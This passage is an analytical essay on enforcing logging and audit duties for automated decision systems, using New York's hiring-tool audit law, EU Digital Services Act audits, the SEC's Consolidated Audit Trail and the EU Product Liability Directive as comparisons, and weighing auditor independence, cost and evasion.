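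One reply is that companies keep most of this material anyway. OpenAI retained many billions of conversations by default before any court ordered it to. But in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger says a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much.

One argument for keeping records despite the privacy risk is that people harmed by an automated decision need them more than anyone. Without a log, a loan applicant could never show that the credit bureau's file failed to arrive. The lender needs the applicant's financial details to make the decision anyway, so an audit trail adds fairly little exposure. The argument is much weaker for a general chatbot, because people discuss their health, marriages and politics with it and it usually makes no decisions about them.

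The number of conversations stored is a bigger worry than the number people read. On the example service with 100 million conversations a day, an auditor who reads 3,000 a month sees one in a million. Six months of complete logs would hold about 18 billion conversations, nearly all of which would never be needed.

Such a service could keep far less. It could run its automated review on every conversation within 30 days, then retain only a random 10,000 a day, the roughly 100,000 a day that the first-stage reviewer flags, and any that a user asks it to keep for a complaint. Over six months that comes to

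110,000 × 183 ≈ 20 million conversations

or about 0.1% of the full archive. The service could keep records of tool calls for longer, with their content encrypted. The price is that investigators who discover a new kind of failure in June could not search January's conversations for it. For loan decisions that loss would be too great, because discrimination may show only across years of cases. For ordinary chat it is probably worth accepting, provided that the law also bars police and litigants from using audit records for other purposes. Without such a bar, even the smaller archive would be open to the next court order.

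## Are audit requirements obeyed, and who enforces them?

The conditions suggested so far would work only if companies obeyed them and somebody noticed violations. The main AI logging duties have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure compliance with them. But New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws have produced many documents but fairly little scrutiny. The US stock market is a more encouraging comparison, because its regulators have an almost complete record of trading, though it took years to build and costs a lot to run.

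### Hiring software in New York

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The main measure is

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

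In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires nothing of an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

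For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

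These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software score a weight of 40% and the interview 35% needs an audit, but one that gives the same software's score 40% and the interview 45% does not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

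The researchers call the result "null compliance". A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or paid for an audit and kept it private. An investigator of a loan decision has the same difficulty interpreting a log that contains no approval. A better rule would require every large employer to file either its audit or its reason for not needing one each year, and failure to file would itself be a violation.

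Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, which could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. A lawsuit might cost the employer far more than a fine from the city. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

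Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had an audit among them. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none advanced. The true selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or about 0.33, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

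Even a diligent auditor has little guidance. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement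 workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These numbers suggest how weak the deterrent was. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the department notices one violation in 17, the expected fine is

$547,500 ÷ 17 ≈ $32,000

This is generous to the city, because it assumes that the department reviews every employer and always imposes the maximum penalty. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

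### Platforms that choose their own auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and places the strictest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duties of these large services include handling complaints about illegal content and assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. Each service must pay an independent auditor every year to assess whether it complies, and must publish the auditor's report.

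Nineteen services published the first reports in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. Many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

The most damaging criticism is that a company can supply criteria for its own audit. An auditor has to decide what a vague duty requires before it can judge whether a company fulfils it. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded legal interpretation. EY instead copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them. Meta defined a timely decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours, and a user who "frequently" posts illegal content as one with seven infringements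 in a year. These limits may be reasonable, but an audit against them mainly shows whether Meta meets its own standards.

The firms were also reluctant to examine algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the company's algorithmic systems, because algorithms may not work consistently or as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. If an audit of our lender's agent had the same exclusion, it would be almost worthless.

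Several auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason, arguing that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this. Skipping these duties also leaves the regulator without a second opinion in the cases where it has most reason to want one.

The social network X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only firm in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It also assessed duties that the European Commission was investigating. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the open investigation, and then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, sees this as a possible sign of "audit capture".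 The law allows a change of auditor, and X may have had other reasons for it, but any auditor that wants to keep a client could conclude that being strict risks losing one.

In the second round, auditors gave positive opinions on 79% of individual obligations, up from 72%, and negative ones on 6%, down from 11%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). But 19 of the 23 services still received a negative opinion overall. KPMG is one of the auditors, and readers can't tell from the figures whether the platforms improved or the audits became easier. X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second round, after changing auditors.

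Services most often failed the obligation to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of the services a negative opinion on it. Auditors seem more willing to find a failure when they can check a notice and its date than when they must judge whether a company has thought hard enough about elections.

A negative audit opinion does not force a company to change. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument, but only the regulator can act on FTI's opinion.

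The same system will soon cover ChatGPT. The EU designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The audits will apply to ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. If the auditor also declines to give an opinion on algorithms, the audits will cover little of that function.

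### A complete record of the stock market

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because they had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the industry to build one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Brokers and exchanges report every order in listed shares and options, along with each change, cancellation, transfer and trade. Most reports are due by the next morning. Software then links them, so an investigator can follow an order from the customer's broker to the final trade. Most brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds. The July 2026 investigators had no comparable audit trail and had to estimate when each agent acted.

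When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both must report it to the trail, so an order that appears in only one report reveals an error or an omission. Dai and colleagues recommend this comparison for agents, and here the law applies it to a whole industry.

The database receives hundreds of billions of records on an ordinary trading day, and running it has cost about $250 million a year. If the daily average is 500 billion and there are 250 trading days, the cost per million records is

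$250 million ÷ (500 billion × 250) × 1 million = $2

At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could log twenty events per conversation for about $1.5 million a year. The real cost would be higher because an AI record often contains much more text than a stock order, but a large provider could still afford it.

Regulators use the trail to reconstruct market disruptions and look for insider trading and manipulation. SEC staff used it, for example, in their 2021 report on the extreme trading in GameStop shares. The trail records who traded, when and at what price, but not why, so investigators still need emails and testimony to prove intent. The system was not complete until 2024, even though a stock order is far more standardised than an agent's tool call.

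The trail has been shrinking since then. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, after years of objections about privacy and hacking. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, which had let exchanges pass the whole cost to brokers. The SEC also relaxed some processing requirements to save money.

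In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The securities industry's main trade group supports the plan, as Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the money first, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). Its concern is reasonable, because a later Congress could weaken the trail by cutting its budget.

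### Inspection, fines and suspension

An inspector can demand records, interview staff and watch a system work. New York's law gave the department that enforces it no power to investigate on its own initiative, which helps explain why it relies on complaints. The European Commission has much stronger powers under the DSA but uses them slowly. By KPMG's count in January 2026, it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, and had concluded three of them, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

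The Commission imposed that fine, of €120 million, on X in December 2025, two years after the investigation began. The fine concerned transparency duties, and the investigation into systemic risk continued. The Commission has since fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million. In November 2026 it issued preliminary findings against another, Temu, which could be fined up to 6% of its annual turnover, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*. Fines this large can matter even to a very large company. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so a fine that arrives after two years may concern a system that no longer exists.

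Suspension works faster, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. But it also harms customers who did nothing wrong, so regulators may hesitate to use it over a missing log. They could start with a smaller step, such as requiring a lender that fails an audit to stop automated declines and have loan officers make those decisions until it passes.

### When missing evidence counts against the company

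Courts can also enforce a logging duty through the rules of evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who sues must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

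Suppose an AI agent controls a heating system that overheats and damages a house. Only the manufacturer has the log, so the owner cannot show what the agent did. Under ordinary rules, the owner might lose for lack of evidence. Under the directive, a manufacturer that withholds the log must prove that the product was not defective. The owner must still prove the damage and usually the causal link, though courts can sometimes presume that link too.

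Under the directive, courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble gives the example of a product without the means of logging that the law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duty starts, a company that leaves out the logger could therefore be at a disadvantage from the start if it is sued.

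These rules have gaps. A company only has to disclose evidence it still holds. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but a claimant normally has three years to sue, so the logs may be deleted before a claim is made. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help our declined loan applicant. A national law on lending could adopt the same principle, for instance by presuming that a decline was unjustified if the lender can't produce the required log.

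### Who should pay the auditor?

The New York and EU laws both let the company choose and pay its auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories reduced their pollution, according to results published in 2013. Software is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors chosen and paid by AI companies have the same incentive to report a pass.

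| Who pays and who chooses | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays an auditor it chooses | Quick to set up, with no public money | A strict auditor may lose the client |
| Companies pay into a fund, and the regulator assigns auditors | The auditor does not depend on the company | The regulator needs enough qualified auditors to assign |
| The government pays and does the audits | No commercial interest in the result | Budgets can fall, and pay may be too low to attract experts |

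The second arrangement looks best for our lender. The regulator could assign an auditor for three years, bar that auditor from selling the lender any other service, and publish its reasons if it replaces the auditor early.

Auditors need to be competent as well as independent. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write that AI audits should use predefined standards, lead to concrete plans, and employ people with standardised training and accreditation. They note that such accreditation is still at an early stage. A regulator could base accreditation partly on how many planted faults an auditor finds in test agents, and publish each auditor's success rate. An auditor that later misses obvious problems in repeat checks could lose its accreditation.

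The regulator should write and publish the criteria, or at least approve them. A firm duty can become optional in its details, as in Australia's technical standard for government AI. Under *Statement 4*, agencies "must" provide end-to-end auditability, but properly configured audit logs are only listed among the things this "may include". An auditor can't easily fail an agency under that wording. The lender's draft rule is stricter because it allows at most eight wrong notices in 300.

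Someone also has to act on the results. A workable rule might give the lender 30 days to fix a failure or dispute it with the regulator. The test would then be repeated on cases the lender has not seen, and a lender that fails again would have to stop automated declines. The regulator should have a deadline too, since a report achieves little if nobody reads it.

### Paperwork, cost and evasion

Critics say mandatory audits turn into paperwork, and experience so far largely supports them. Companies can produce risk assessments, and auditors can check that they exist, without anyone testing the service. Albert warns that even a critical audit can strengthen this habit if it treats a complicated social problem as a checklist. The best response is to audit results instead of procedures wherever possible. An auditor who reruns 300 loan decisions will learn something they could not have learned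 from the lender's policy documents. Some duties, such as protecting public debate, have no comparable test, so the critics' objection remains strong for them.

Cost is a problem mainly for small companies. Suppose an audit costs $60,000 a year whatever the lender's size. A lender with 2,000 applications a year would pay $30 for each, while one with two million would pay three cents. The DSA avoids this problem by requiring audits only of the largest services, but a small lender can treat its applicants just as unfairly as a large one. For loans, it would be better to share the work. One auditor could test an agent for all the lenders that buy it, then run a shorter check of each lender's instructions and credit policy. New York allows employers that use the same tool to pool their data for an audit, though pooled results can hide bias at a single employer. A small lender could also use a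 scorecard, which costs very little to test.

The third objection is that companies will escape by moving abroad or by using open models, whose weights anyone can download. Moving abroad gives them limited protection, because a company that wants European customers usually needs some presence in Europe. The Commission has been able to proceed against AliExpress and Temu, although both are Chinese. The Product Liability Directive also lets an injured person sue the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Our lender has local staff, bank accounts and probably a licence, so a regulator can enforce the rules against it wherever its model runs.

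A lender that uses an open model has these duties too. The lender controls the harness, so it can write the log, and it can keep an old version of the model for reruns without asking a supplier. This may make an audit easier. A condition on selling services does not cover someone who downloads a model and uses it privately to commit fraud, because that person sells no service. They also have no reason to keep a log, so police would have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as bank transfers and the victims' messages.
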